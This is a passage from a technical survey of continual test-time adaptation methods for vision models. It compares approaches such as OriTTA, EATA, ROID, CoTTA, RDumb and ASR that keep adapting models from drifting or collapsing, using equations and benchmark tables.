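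The distilled images seem to carry information about the source data, not only about the network used to distill them. Images distilled with a smaller network, ResNet-18, helped ResNet-50 almost as much as images distilled with ResNet-50 itself. Jang and colleagues also trained new classifiers on each small set of distilled images alone and tested them on real source images. Sets that produced more accurate classifiers also tended to help adaptation more. However, ten images for each of 1,000 classes take 1.55 GB of storage, compared with about 8 MB for 1,000 class means.

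An operator may also be able to collect a few real images that resemble the source data. Alfarra, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Source Based Auxiliary Tasks*, suggest storing some unlabelled photographs taken in clear weather. Their method, DISTA, minimises entropy on target images while using distillation to train the model to reproduce the source model's predictions on the stored photographs, without creating any synthetic images.

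When the model was restarted for each corruption, DISTA had an error rate of 50.4% on ImageNet-C, compared with 51.9% for EATA. With only 500 stored images, its error rate was 51.1%. Training on the clean images' true labels gave 51.0%, slightly worse than copying the source model's predictions. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that copying helps by keeping the model's behaviour close to the original, which makes adaptation more stable.

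As with FOZO, the 50.4% is probably somewhat optimistic, because the clean images came from ImageNet's validation set and the full version had the clean original of every test image. With 500 images, it had only 1% of the originals and kept about half of the improvement.

### Class names as prototypes

For CLIP and similar models, text can replace the source images. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and its training brings each image's vector close to its caption's vector. The text vectors for "car", "cyclist" and "pedestrian" can therefore serve as class prototypes.

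A text vector is a single point, so it contains no information about how much images of cars vary. It also doesn't have to match the average image of a car, because CLIP's training only requires an image to be more similar to its own caption than to other captions.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, start from the text vectors and gradually bring in test images. Their method, ADAPT, keeps a small memory of the images that CLIP assigns most confidently to each class. It then places the class centre at

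μ_c = α m_c + (1 − α) t_c,  α = n_c / (n_c + β)

where t_c is the text vector and m_c is the weighted average feature of the stored images. The weights are CLIP's probabilities for class c, and n_c is their sum. The constant β sets how strongly the text counts. If β is 5 and the memory holds five images with a probability of 0.8 each, n_c is 4 and the images supply 44% of the centre. The memory has a fixed size, so n_c can't grow without limit and the text vector always keeps some influence.

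The stored images also provide a covariance matrix shared by all classes. Zhang and colleagues use the class centres and this matrix to calculate predictions with a formula, without training the network. This keeps the encoders fixed, but the class centres can still drift if images misclassified with high confidence enter the memory.

### How OriTTA constructs its targets

Hwang and colleagues' method, OriTTA, uses neither source images nor text. It adapts to one image at a time and changes only the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers. It gets all its targets from the source model before the test stream begins.

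The method first makes one synthetic image per class. For the car class, for example, it starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels for 1,000 steps to make the model as confident as possible that the image shows a car. A small penalty keeps neighbouring pixels similar. The method uses only the feature the model extracts from the image, so the image doesn't have to look like a car to a person.

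OriTTA then removes the part of each feature that doesn't affect the classifier's predictions. It subtracts the average row from each classifier row and scales the result to length 1, giving a direction v_c for each class. It then projects features onto the space that these directions span. In the ResNet-50, this discards 1,049 of the feature's 2,048 dimensions.

The next step is to choose a new origin. Many networks produce only non-negative feature entries, so all features lie to one side of zero and class features point in similar directions. Suppose the car feature is (5, 4) and the pedestrian feature is (4, 5). Seen from (0, 0), they are only 13 degrees apart, but seen from (4.5, 4.5), they lie in opposite directions. OriTTA finds such a point, ω, by minimising over z

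Σ (v_c · z + β_c)² + λ‖z − a‖²

Here β_c is the constant b_c after the same centring and scaling, and a is the average feature of the synthetic images. The term for class c is zero where that class has exactly the average score, so the sum favours points where the classifier is undecided. The second part keeps ω near the synthetic features, with λ set to the number of classes divided by 100. In the example, the classifier is undecided along the line where the two entries are equal, and the second part selects the point (4.5, 4.5) on that line.

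Finally, each class gets a fixed ideal point,

μ_c = ω + s v_c

where s is the median distance of the projected synthetic features from ω. Every ideal point is therefore equally far from the new origin.

During adaptation, OriTTA combines three losses:

- The angular loss brings a feature closer to the axis of its predicted class than to the other axes. An axis is the line through ω and an ideal point. With d_c as the distance to the axis of class c, ŷ as the predicted class and τ = √s, the loss is −log [exp(−d_ŷ/τ) / Σ exp(−d_c/τ)].
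- The radial loss penalises a feature that lies further from ω than s plus a margin.
- The memory loss applies to one stored image per class and penalises the squared distance between its feature and the ideal point of that class.

The angular and radial losses apply only to features that lie in a wide cone around the predicted class's axis and are among roughly the fifth of features closest to that class's ideal point. The memory initially holds the synthetic images. When the model classifies a test image with low enough entropy, that image replaces the stored one for its predicted class. The new image keeps that label, so later drift in the model can't change it. Every 30 images, the memory loss updates the model on 20 classes, taken in rotation, or on all classes if there are fewer than 20.

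OriTTA also reclassifies the whole memory every 200 images. A healthy model should spread the stored images over all the classes, even if the current test images show only cars. If the model assigns more than a quarter of the stored images to a single class, OriTTA restores the source weights and refills the memory with synthetic images.

### Accuracy on one image at a time

Hwang and colleagues tested OriTTA on ImageNet-C with 50,000 images per corruption and a ResNet-50 that uses group normalisation. SAR, DeYO and ReCAP are refinements of Tent that also rely on entropy minimisation. The version of EATA in this comparison leaves out its weight penalty, which requires clean images to calculate, so it is the same as ETA. The first three columns of results give average accuracy, and the last gives the share of 100 separate fog runs in which accuracy fell below 5%, all in percent:

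| Method | Shuffled, with restarts | Shuffled, continual | Grouped by class, continual | Fog runs that collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 100 |
| EATA | 38.2 | 27.3 | 7.6 | 0 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 | 0 |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 66 |
| ReCAP | 46.9 | 13.9 | 10.9 | 33 |
| SaTeen | 45.2 | 10.8 | 11.8 | 62 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 40.8 | 42.0 | 0 |

OriTTA has the highest average in every setting, and its lead is much larger without restarts. EATA and SAR also never collapsed in fog, but they averaged only 46.2% and 33.2% there, compared with OriTTA's 59.0%.

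OriTTA is less accurate than the best rival on the first three corruptions, which are all kinds of noise. With restarts, it trails by two to three points on each. In the continual run on shuffled images, the gap grows to 5.6 points on the second corruption and 10 points on the third. ReCAP is also ahead on the fourth, but its accuracy drops to 3.5% on the fifth. ReCAP would have been the better choice for a stream that ended after the first four corruptions, or 200,000 images.

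OriTTA can still collapse when it runs continually. On shuffled streams, its detector triggers about five resets per run, including one in every run during the third corruption. Much of its advantage in continual runs comes from the reset rule. When Hwang and colleagues gave SAR the same detector and reset, its accuracy on the class-grouped continual stream rose from 21.6% to 38.5%, close to OriTTA's 42.0%. When the model was restarted for each corruption, SAR with the new reset reached only 36.3%, against 49.0% for OriTTA, so OriTTA's loss functions matter more in that setting.

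The angular loss contributes most of that accuracy. Removing it lowers OriTTA's average on the class-grouped stream with restarts by 13.9 points, while removing the radial loss lowers it by 1.0 and removing the memory loss by 0.8.

Adaptation also slows the model down. Processing the 750,000 images took OriTTA 5.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for the unadapted model, 2.8 for Tent and 12.0 for SAR. When large, varied batches are available, a simpler method can do better. On CIFAR-10-C, OriTTA reached 73.4% processing one image at a time, while Guha Majumdar and Saha got 79.6% with ordinary batches by using batch statistics without any training.

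### What the memory loss prevents

The memory loss seems unimportant on ImageNet-C, but there each class is absent only while short blocks of other classes pass. Hwang and colleagues therefore removed the loss on streams with longer blocks, restarting for each corruption:

| Benchmark | Images per class block | Accuracy with memory loss | Accuracy without | Resets per run with memory loss | Resets per run without |
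|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50 | 49.0% | 48.2% | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 100 | 61.7% | 60.3% | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 1,000 | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.5 | 37.1 |

On CIFAR-10-C, removing the loss also reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between runs from 1.5 to 0.7 points. This doesn't mean the model adapted more reliably, because it reset about every 4,000 images and so spent most of the stream near its source weights, which are the same in every run. Its accuracy of 60.9% is also much closer to the standard unadapted network's 56.5%.

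The pattern across corruptions supports this explanation. Without the memory loss, accuracy fell by 13 to 22 points on the three kinds of noise, where the source model does badly. On snow and brightness changes, where it does well, accuracy rose by almost two points. Resets can undo a collapse, but they also erase what the model has learned, and 37 resets didn't make up for the missing memory loss.

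The three benchmarks don't isolate the effect of block length, because they also use different networks and numbers of classes. The memory loss also goes through the classes at different rates, covering all ten CIFAR-10 classes every 30 images but taking 1,500 images to cover the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Testing several block lengths on one benchmark would show how much block length matters.

### What a synthetic prototype represents

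A source prototype marks where the features of real cars lay, whereas OriTTA's synthetic car is an input that the classifier scores very highly as a car, and many different inputs can do that. When Hwang and colleagues regenerated the ImageNet images from other random starting points, a typical new image's feature was 0.75 s away from the old one, where s is the distance from the new origin to an ideal point.

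The average over 1,000 synthetic images is much more stable, and ω moved by at most 0.03 s. The origin is therefore reproducible, but it may not lie at the centre of the real source features, because all the synthetic images come from the same model and procedure and could be off in the same direction.

The synthetic average is a poor guide when there are only ten classes. Raising λ draws ω towards that average, and on CIFAR-10-C, raising it from 0.1 to 10 cut accuracy from 73.4% to 63.0%. But on ImageNet-C, Hwang and colleagues could drop the classifier term and use the synthetic average alone without losing accuracy.

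The ideal points describe the data even less accurately. For the ResNet-50, the median cosine similarity between a synthetic feature and its class axis is 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. So even the features of images that the model classifies most confidently don't lie near the ideal points. The points are also spaced almost evenly, whereas the features of real cars are probably closer to those of trucks than to those of trees.

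OriTTA can still work because the classifier head is frozen. Moving a feature towards the ideal point for the class "car" moves it further into the region that the head labels "car", whether or not any real car ever produced such a feature. Wrong predictions are as much of a problem as with source prototypes.

The ablations moderately support the geometry itself. Keeping the dimensions that the classifier ignores lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 2.6 points on average and by 10.7 points on fog. Moving the origin back to zero lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 2.0 points. With a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, there are no dimensions to discard, and OriTTA's lead over the best competing method shrinks to between 0.4 and 1.3 points.

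Hwang and colleagues tested only artificial corruptions. They also warn that the method needs class directions to be spread almost evenly, which they don't expect in a model trained on classes of very unequal size. A roadside camera's training set could easily be this unbalanced, with far more cars than cyclists.

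## Penalising, restoring and resetting the weights

An operator who has only a model's weights can't compute source features, but does have an exact copy of the source model. Many methods therefore limit drift by penalising movement away from the source weights, restoring some source values after each update, or resetting the weights when the model seems to be failing.

### Penalising changes to important weights

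EATA, which earlier sections described as ETA with an added weight penalty, comes from Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. The penalty is

β Σ ω_i (θ_i − θ_i,source)²

where the sum runs over the scales and shifts that the method updates, ω_i is the importance of each one, and β sets the overall strength. To find the importances, Niu and colleagues run images similar to the source data through the source model and treat each predicted class as the true label. They then compute how steeply the loss changes with each weight. The importance ω_i is the average of that slope squared, a standard estimate of what statisticians call Fisher information.

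If the slope is typically 0.1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, their importances are 0.01 and 0.0001. The penalty for moving the first weight is then 100 times the penalty for moving the second by the same amount. This partly corrects the main weakness of plain weight distance, which ignores how much each weight affects the predictions. But EATA computes the importances once, at the source weights, and they may become less accurate as the model moves away.

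The method needs some source-like images, though not their labels. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 and found that 300 were enough for stable results. The roadside camera could collect such images on clear days.

ETA is EATA without the penalty, so comparing the two isolates the penalty's effect. On ImageNet-C with restarts, the penalty makes almost no difference, with average error rates of 51.9% for ETA and 52.2% for EATA. On the much longer medium CCC stream, Press and colleagues measured 35.4% accuracy for EATA, whereas ETA falls to about 1%. The protection is incomplete, though, since EATA with a vision transformer scored 38.5% on the same stream, below the unadapted model's 42.0%.

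### Blending in the source weights

A method can also apply the anchor after each ordinary update, by blending in some of the source weights. The second section stated that this is equivalent to minimising half the squared distance to the updated weights θ̃ plus λ/2 times the squared distance to the source weights θ₀, and *DESA-TTA* gives the proof. At weights θ, the slope of that sum is (θ − θ̃) + λ(θ − θ₀). Setting it to zero gives (1 + λ)θ = θ̃ + λθ₀, and dividing by 1 + λ gives

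θ = (1 − α)θ̃ + αθ₀,  α = λ/(1 + λ)

The sum curves upwards in every direction, so this is its only minimum. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives θ − θ₀ = (1 − α)(θ̃ − θ₀), so each blend reduces the distance from the source by a fraction α.

Repeating the blend after every update limits how far the weights can go. Suppose each update adds the same step g to a weight whose displacement from its source value is d. The update and blend together change d to (1 − α)(d + g), which stops changing when

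d = g(1 − α)/α

| Share of source weights α | Displacement settles at | Updates to get halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 999 steps | 693 |
| 0.01 | 99 steps | 69 |
| 0.1 | 9 steps | 7 |

Without an anchor, the 117,000 updates of a CCC run would move the weight 117,000 steps if every step had the same sign. If the signs were random, the steps would mostly cancel, and the typical displacement would be about 342 steps without an anchor and 7 with α = 0.01.

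The cap is the same whether the updates are right or wrong. If correcting for fog required moving a weight 150 steps, an anchor with α = 0.01 would stop it at 99, even if every update were in the right direction. A labelling error that always pushed the weight in the same direction would also move it up to 99 steps.

A cap also does not guarantee that the model stops before it collapses. In the first section's toy example, the shift b should fall to −1.5 but rises until the model classifies every image as a car. With an anchor at α = 0.1, b still rises to about 3.7, far past the point of collapse. With α = 0.4, b stops at about 0.25 and the model gets five of the six images right, the same as without adaptation. The anchor does not move b towards the correct value in either case.

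ROID, which appeared earlier as a host for distilled images, uses this kind of blending. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, update the scales and shifts by

θ ← 0.99 θ̃ + 0.01 θ₀

They wanted to prevent a loss of generality as well as forgetting. In a preliminary test, they ran Tent on 40,000 images with one type of corruption, then tested the adapted model on other images, covering every corruption type. A higher learning rate improved accuracy on the same corruption and similar ones, but lowered it on the others and on clean images. The same happened with true labels, so wrong pseudo-labels can't be the only cause, and training on a narrow set of images can itself make a model worse on different ones.

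Their ablation shows when blending matters. These are error rates in percent, averaged over several test configurations, for a version of ROID with its main loss but without its later additions:

| Order of the stream | Unadapted | Without blending | With blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition after another | 61.7 | 46.1 | 45.0 |
| Conditions mixed at random | 57.7 | 46.4 | 46.9 |
| One condition after another, sorted by class | 54.6 | 60.4 | 46.7 |
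| Conditions mixed, class-correlated | 48.8 | 61.1 | 44.9 |

In a class-correlated stream, many consecutive updates favour the same class, which is close to the constant push in the calculation. Blending lowers the error rate on such streams by 14 to 16 points, and without it the method does worse than the unadapted model. When the conditions are mixed at random but the classes are not grouped, the updates vary more and blending slightly raises the error rate.

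### Restoring weights at random

CoTTA, the method that Wang and colleagues proposed when they introduced continual TTA, restores a few weights completely instead of moving all of them a little. After each update of the student, it applies

W ← M ⊙ W₀ + (1 − M) ⊙ W

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry of the mask M is 1 with probability p = 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so on average one weight in a hundred returns to its source value.

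Averaged over the random choices, this is the same as blending with α = p, and under a constant push the average displacement is again 99 steps. But displacement varies widely between weights, because some have just been restored while about 13% have gone more than 200 steps since their last restoration. CoTTA makes its predictions with an EMA teacher, which smooths out the jumps caused by restoration.

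On CIFAR-10-C, adding restoration lowered CoTTA's average error rate from 17.4% to 16.2%. It made little difference on the first three corruptions, raising the error slightly on two of them. It helped more on later corruptions, cutting the error from 13.6% to 10.6% on the twelfth, reduced contrast. On the repeated driving scenes where Tent's score kept falling, CoTTA scored 70.9 in fog in the first round and 70.8 in the tenth.

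CoTTA collapses on CCC. Press and colleagues measured 7.7% accuracy on the medium version, less than half the unadapted model's. However, they ran CoTTA with only 0.1% of the weights restored per update, which by the calculation above lets a constant push move the average weight ten times as far as it would under Wang and colleagues' setting. The weaker restoration may have contributed to the collapse, but they didn't test a higher rate in this experiment.

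### An anchor that tightens with drift

A fixed α faces a trade-off, since it has to be small enough to allow adaptation and large enough to stop errors from building up. *DESA-TTA* makes it depend on how far the student has already moved. For each group of adapted weights, the method divides the total absolute change by the total absolute size of the source weights, then averages these ratios to get the drift δ. The share of source weights is then

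α = 0.035 δ² / (δ² + 0.07²)

When the weights have moved by 2% of their size, α is only 0.003, so the anchor hardly restrains the early updates. At 7%, α is 0.0175, half its maximum, and at 20% it is 0.031. Because α never reaches 0.035, the same update repeated at every step can always hold a weight away from its source value by at least 27 times the size of that update.

DESA-TTA adapts object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and name them. Its main tests use YOLO-World, a detector that takes the names of the classes as text. A teacher-student method updates the detector after each image, and a separate rule adjusts how quickly the teacher follows the student. The ablation keeps that rule and changes only how the student stays close to its source weights. The scores are average precision, where higher is better and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one well enough:

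| How the student stays close | Artistic styles | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Squared penalty in the loss | 45.1 | 44.2 |
| Blend with fixed α | 46.4 | 45.8 |
| CoTTA | 46.0 | 47.1 |
| Blend with drift-dependent α | 47.3 | 48.5 |

The unadapted detector scores 39.1 on the artistic styles and 34.0 on the corrupted photographs. Each style stream contains 500 to 1,000 pictures, and each corruption stream contains 4,952. Every kind of anchor helped on the corruption streams, where the drift-dependent one added 5.4 points. On the style streams, it added only 0.7 points and the others lowered the score. The best maximum for α was also higher on the corruption streams (0.045) than on the style streams (0.025). Longer streams involve more updates and so more error for an anchor to limit, while on a short stream a strong anchor mostly hinders adaptation.

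The squared penalty and the fixed blend give different results despite the equivalence, because the proof covers a penalty that the method minimises exactly after the update. A penalty inside the loss goes through the optimiser, here AdamW, which rescales the gradient of each weight and so changes the strength of the pull towards the source.

These streams are long for object detection, but each contains a single condition and starts from the source weights. They show that anchoring limits the build-up of errors within one condition. They don't test a change from fog to night, or a run as long as CCC's, which has more than twenty times as many updates as the longest stream in the ablation.

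### Resetting on a timer

Press and colleagues proposed a much simpler method, RDumb, which runs ETA and restores all the adapted weights to their source values every 1,000 updates, or every 64,000 images with batches of 64. If every update moved the weights by the same amount in the same direction, their distance from the source would grow to 1,000 steps and then return to zero at the reset. They chose the interval using types of corruption held out from the main tests.

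RDumb outperformed every other method tested. On the easy, medium and hard versions of CCC, its accuracy was 49.3%, 38.9% and 9.6%, compared with 48.2%, 35.4% and 8.7% for EATA. On the 15 concatenated ImageNet-C corruptions, it scored 46.5% against EATA's 41.8%. In these tests, letting the model adapt freely and periodically resetting it worked better than restraining it continuously.

Each reset also discards what the model has learned. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points, and the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets. Sójka and colleagues also object to these sudden drops, and point out that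 no single reset interval is likely to suit every stream.

One remedy is to choose when to reset the model. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets it when the entropy or KL divergence of its predictions signals drift. On medium CCC, this raised accuracy by two to three points over RDumb.

In *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues use feature statistics to decide when to restore the weights. The method runs every batch through an unadapted copy of the source model and keeps running averages of the means and variances in the copy's last normalisation layers. A sudden rise in the KL divergence between these averages and the current batch's statistics suggests that the condition has changed and triggers a full reset. Because the copy never adapts, the divergence reflects changes in the images rather than in the model.

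With DUA, a method that gradually updates the normalisation statistics, the detector reduced the error rate on CIFAR-100-C from 44.9% under continuous adaptation to 37.0%, the same as restarting at the known boundaries. But each corruption in this benchmark begins abruptly. A fog that thickens slowly might never produce a clear peak. A model can also collapse while the condition stays the same.

### Choosing when and which layers to reset

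Lim and colleagues' method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for signs of collapse in the predictions. For each batch, it averages the class scores over the images and turns the averages into probabilities p(c) with the softmax function. It then computes the concentration

K = Σ p(c) log p(c)

which is the entropy with its sign reversed. With 1,000 classes, K is −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability. ASR compares K with a running average K̄ of its past values. If K is higher than K̄, it resets the share

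r = 0.5 + 20(K − K̄)

of the layers, up to a maximum of all of them. It starts with the layers nearest the output, because earlier research found that wrong labels damage those first. If K exceeds K̄ by 0.01, ASR resets the last 70% of the layers, and a gap of 0.025 or more resets them all.

After each reset, K̄ returns to a fixed high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset is likely. For the ResNet-50 in the experiments, this value is −6.2, the concentration of predictions spread evenly over 500 of the 1,000 classes.

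ASR then tries to recover useful changes that the reset erased. While the model adapts, the method averages its weights and their Fisher importances. At each reset, it merges these into long-term averages θ̄ and F̄. It adds a penalty to the loss that has the same form as EATA's but a different target:

λ Σ F̄_i (θ_i − θ̄_i)²

EATA pulls important weights towards their source values, whereas this penalty pulls them towards values the model learned during earlier adaptation. The averaging between resets counts every update equally, because the weights are most likely to be corrupted just before a reset.

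Lim and colleagues ran several methods on CCC with the same code. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ETA with timed resets (RDumb) | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with timed resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
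| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Some of these results differ from those of Press and colleagues. EATA collapses on the hard version here but scored 8.7% in their tests, so its penalty may not protect reliably against collapse under severe corruption. ROID's blending prevents collapse at all three levels. Adding timed resets to ROID helps only on the hard version, where there is more error to erase, while ASR helps on all three.

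ASR's lead on the hard version may be slightly overstated, because Lim and colleagues tuned ASR on a small part of one hard CCC run. However, the same settings also gave the best results on their other benchmarks. On one of these, which repeats four corruptions 20 times, the accuracy of ROID with ASR rose from 35.7% on the first pass to 43.0% on the last, while ROID with timed resets stayed at about 36% because it kept losing what it had learned.

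In an ablation on one CCC run per difficulty level, ASR with ROID averaged 38.3%. Resetting at a fixed interval reduced the average to 35.9%, and resetting every layer reduced it to 35.4%. Removing the recovery penalty lowered the average by only half a point. The exact share of layers reset also matters little, since always resetting the last half gave 37.9%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from resetting at the right time and not resetting the early layers.

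A high concentration can also mean that most of the camera's images show cars. Lim and colleagues argue that a false alarm does little harm, because a skewed batch would have produced biased updates anyway. When they made the trigger more sensitive on concatenated ImageNet-C, both false alarms and accuracy increased. With moderately skewed batches, ASR still raised ROID's accuracy from 48.3% to 49.1%.

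They also argue that K̄ rises when the classes in the stream are unbalanced, so that a lasting skew stops triggering resets. But under ASR's update rule, K̄ can't rise between resets, because any batch with a K above K̄ triggers a reset. If the camera recorded nothing but cars for ten minutes, K could stay above even the starting value of K̄. ASR would then reset the model after every batch and prevent any lasting adaptation.

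### Weight methods compared with feature alignment

Weight methods and feature alignment differ in what they need to store and in what they can prevent:

| Method | What it stores | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| EATA | Source values and importances of the adapted weights | Changes to weights that matter for source-like images |
| ROID, DESA-TTA | Source values of the adapted weights | Total displacement |
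| CoTTA | Source values of all weights | How long a weight can drift before it returns |
| RDumb | Source values of the adapted weights | Number of updates between resets |
| ASR | Source values, plus averages of past weights and importances | Concentration of predictions in a few classes |
| Overall feature matching | Feature means and variances or covariances | Departures from the overall source distribution |
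| Source prototypes | One mean feature per class | Distance from the source mean of the predicted class |

For ResNet-50, the adapted scales and shifts total about 53,000 numbers, far fewer than the source prototypes for 1,000 classes but more than the feature means and variances. More important in practice, most weight methods need neither source images nor a substitute for them. CoTTA needs more memory than most weight methods because it trains the whole network and so has to keep a copy of all 25.5 million weights.

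A weight anchor also works without accurate predictions, because it always pulls the model towards the source weights. A prototype loss can move the model in the wrong direction if an image is mislabelled. The anchor only restrains the model, so another loss has to correct for fog.

Published comparisons are hard to interpret because the methods differ in several ways at once. Marsden and colleagues compared ROID and EATA with RMT, the teacher-student method that uses source prototypes. On continual ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50, ROID had the lowest error rate of the three and RMT the highest, as in the previous section's table of host methods. With one vision transformer, RMT's error rate was 72.9%, compared with 60.2% for the unadapted model and 45.0% for ROID. But ROID also weights images by certainty and diversity, and RMT trains with a teacher and a contrastive loss, so the gap doesn't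 show how much better blending works than prototypes.

Lim and colleagues compared reset rules alone by adding each one to ROID without the rest of the method it came from. DA-TTA's rule, which resets when feature statistics suggest a new condition, raised accuracy on one hard CCC run from 11.8% to 15.5% but lowered it by about four points on the easy and medium versions. ASR's rule raised accuracy to 19.4% on the hard version and by one to one and a half points on the other two. CCC changes its corruptions in small steps, which may make it a poor match for a rule that depends on detecting new conditions.

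The two approaches can also complement each other. EATA and ROID already anchor the weights, but as earlier sections described, prototype losses still improved EATA and losses on distilled images still improved ROID.

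## What staying close costs in the ability to adapt

Everything that keeps a model close to its source also limits changes that would help it adapt. For example, prototype losses reduced RMT's accuracy on fog by three points, and frequent resets kept OriTTA near its source weights when it ran without its memory loss. Researchers call a model's ability to learn from new data its plasticity, and its ability to keep what it has already learned its stability.

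### Two kinds of lost plasticity

A model can lose plasticity in two ways, which need opposite remedies. In the first, the network can still learn, but a penalty or a fixed training target stops it from moving as far as it should. Loosening this constraint helps. In the second, long training has changed the network so much that further training no longer improves it, even with good targets. Moving some weights back to their source values may help.

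To measure how a pull toward the source affects accuracy, experimenters can run the same method on the same stream with a stronger and a weaker pull. Measuring a loss of learning capacity requires a different test. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) defines the k-step gain, the relative fall in a model's loss after k gradient steps on a new task. If 100 steps lower the loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the gain is 25%; if they lower a heavily trained network's loss only to 1.9, the gain is 5%. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) also measures capacity by training the model briefly, then discards those updates so that the test doesn't affect the model. It found that capacity declined even when the kind of training data never changed, and that the decline began later in a model with 27 million weights than in one with 5 million.

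Indirect signs of plasticity loss are less reliable. One proposed cause is dormant units, which have stopped responding to almost any input. Another is weight growth, but *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* found that average weight size alone didn't explain the loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proves with counterexamples that some widely used diagnostics fail to predict how well a network will learn its next task.

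Work on test-time adaptation has measured plasticity more loosely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) equate it with classification accuracy in *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation*. On part of medium CCC, they compared continuously adapting models with copies reset at intervals. Tent, EATA and the pseudo-labelling method RPL all became less accurate than their reset copies, and the gap widened over time.

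This comparison can't separate lost learning capacity from error accumulation, because a reset removes both. A k-step test could separate them. An experimenter would briefly train copies of the adapted and source weights on the same labelled images of a new condition. If both copies learned equally fast, the adapted network would still have its capacity, and its pseudo-labels would be at fault. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute much of the decline to error accumulation. Their follow-up, *Adaptive and Balanced Re-initialization for Long-timescale Continual Test-time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026), refers to "long-term performance" instead of plasticity.

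Both papers decide when to intervene by counting label flips, which are images whose predicted class changes between one update and the next. The count usually falls at first, and a later rise tends to come with falling accuracy. The 2026 method, ABR, waits for a rapid rise in a smoothed, confidence-weighted version of this count, F, and then sets the weights to

θ ← λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ,  λ = F / (F + F_min)

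where F_min is the lowest value of F so far. Since F is above F_min whenever ABR intervenes, the source weights always make up more than half of the mixture. If F has tripled, they make up three quarters.

ABR reached 43.7% accuracy on medium CCC, compared with 38.9% for RDumb, which fully resets the model at fixed intervals. The timing of resets also matters, since resetting RPL at four arbitrary intervals did no better than never resetting it.

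Lost capacity may not be the main problem on CCC. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks lose less capacity when their data changes gradually. The data in CCC does change gradually, yet collapse there is severe. Experiments with teacher-student methods also support this view, because changing only the source of the training targets can prevent most of the decline.

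### How an EMA teacher loses its link to the source

An EMA teacher was meant to provide stability. After batch n, its weights become

θ_teacher,n = β θ_teacher,n−1 + (1 − β) θ_student,n

with β usually set to 0.999. Sójka and colleagues expand this rule back to the first batch:

θ_teacher,n = βⁿ θ₀ + (1 − β) Σ βⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_student,i

The sum runs over all batches i from 1 to n, so βⁿ is the share of the teacher that comes directly from the source weights. With β = 0.999, it falls to half after 693 batches. One pass through CIFAR-10-C takes about 2,350 batches of 64 images, which gives these shares:

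| Batches so far | Source share, β = 0.999 | Source share, β = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 47,000 (20 passes) | practically 0 | 0.9% |
| 235,000 (100 passes) | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Once the source weights' share in the EMA teacher is near zero, the teacher is an average of the student's recent weights and follows the student. It may still be close to the source, because the student started there. But if the student moves one step in the same direction after every batch, the teacher eventually moves just as fast, 999 steps behind, so averaging delays drift without limiting it. Blending 0.1% of the source weights into the student after each update would instead keep the student within 999 steps of the source.

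Sójka and colleagues compared this teacher with one whose weights never change (β = 1). The student can still learn from a frozen teacher, because the two models receive differently altered versions of each image and the student has to produce consistent predictions. The teacher's outputs can also change, because its normalisation layers use statistics from the target stream. When the teacher used stored source statistics instead, the accuracy of CoTTA with the frozen teacher fell from 35.4% to 17.6% on repeated ImageNet-C.

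The first experiment removed everything from CoTTA except its consistency loss. On one pass through ImageNet-C, the student reached 27.3% accuracy with an EMA teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one, a small difference. Over 20 passes, it averaged 7.9% with the EMA teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one.

### Gains and losses from freezing the teacher

The main experiment froze the teacher in four complete methods. CoTTA and RoTTA appeared in earlier sections. AdaContrast trains the student to give similar features to altered versions of the same image, and PETAL extends CoTTA with a penalty based on the source weights. DomainNet-126 tests a model trained on photographs on other kinds of pictures. The first four streams repeat 20 times, and CCC runs once, on its medium version. These are the accuracies in percent, with batches of 64:

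| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| Batch statistics only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| AdaContrast, EMA teacher | 81.8 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 61.7 | 2.4 |
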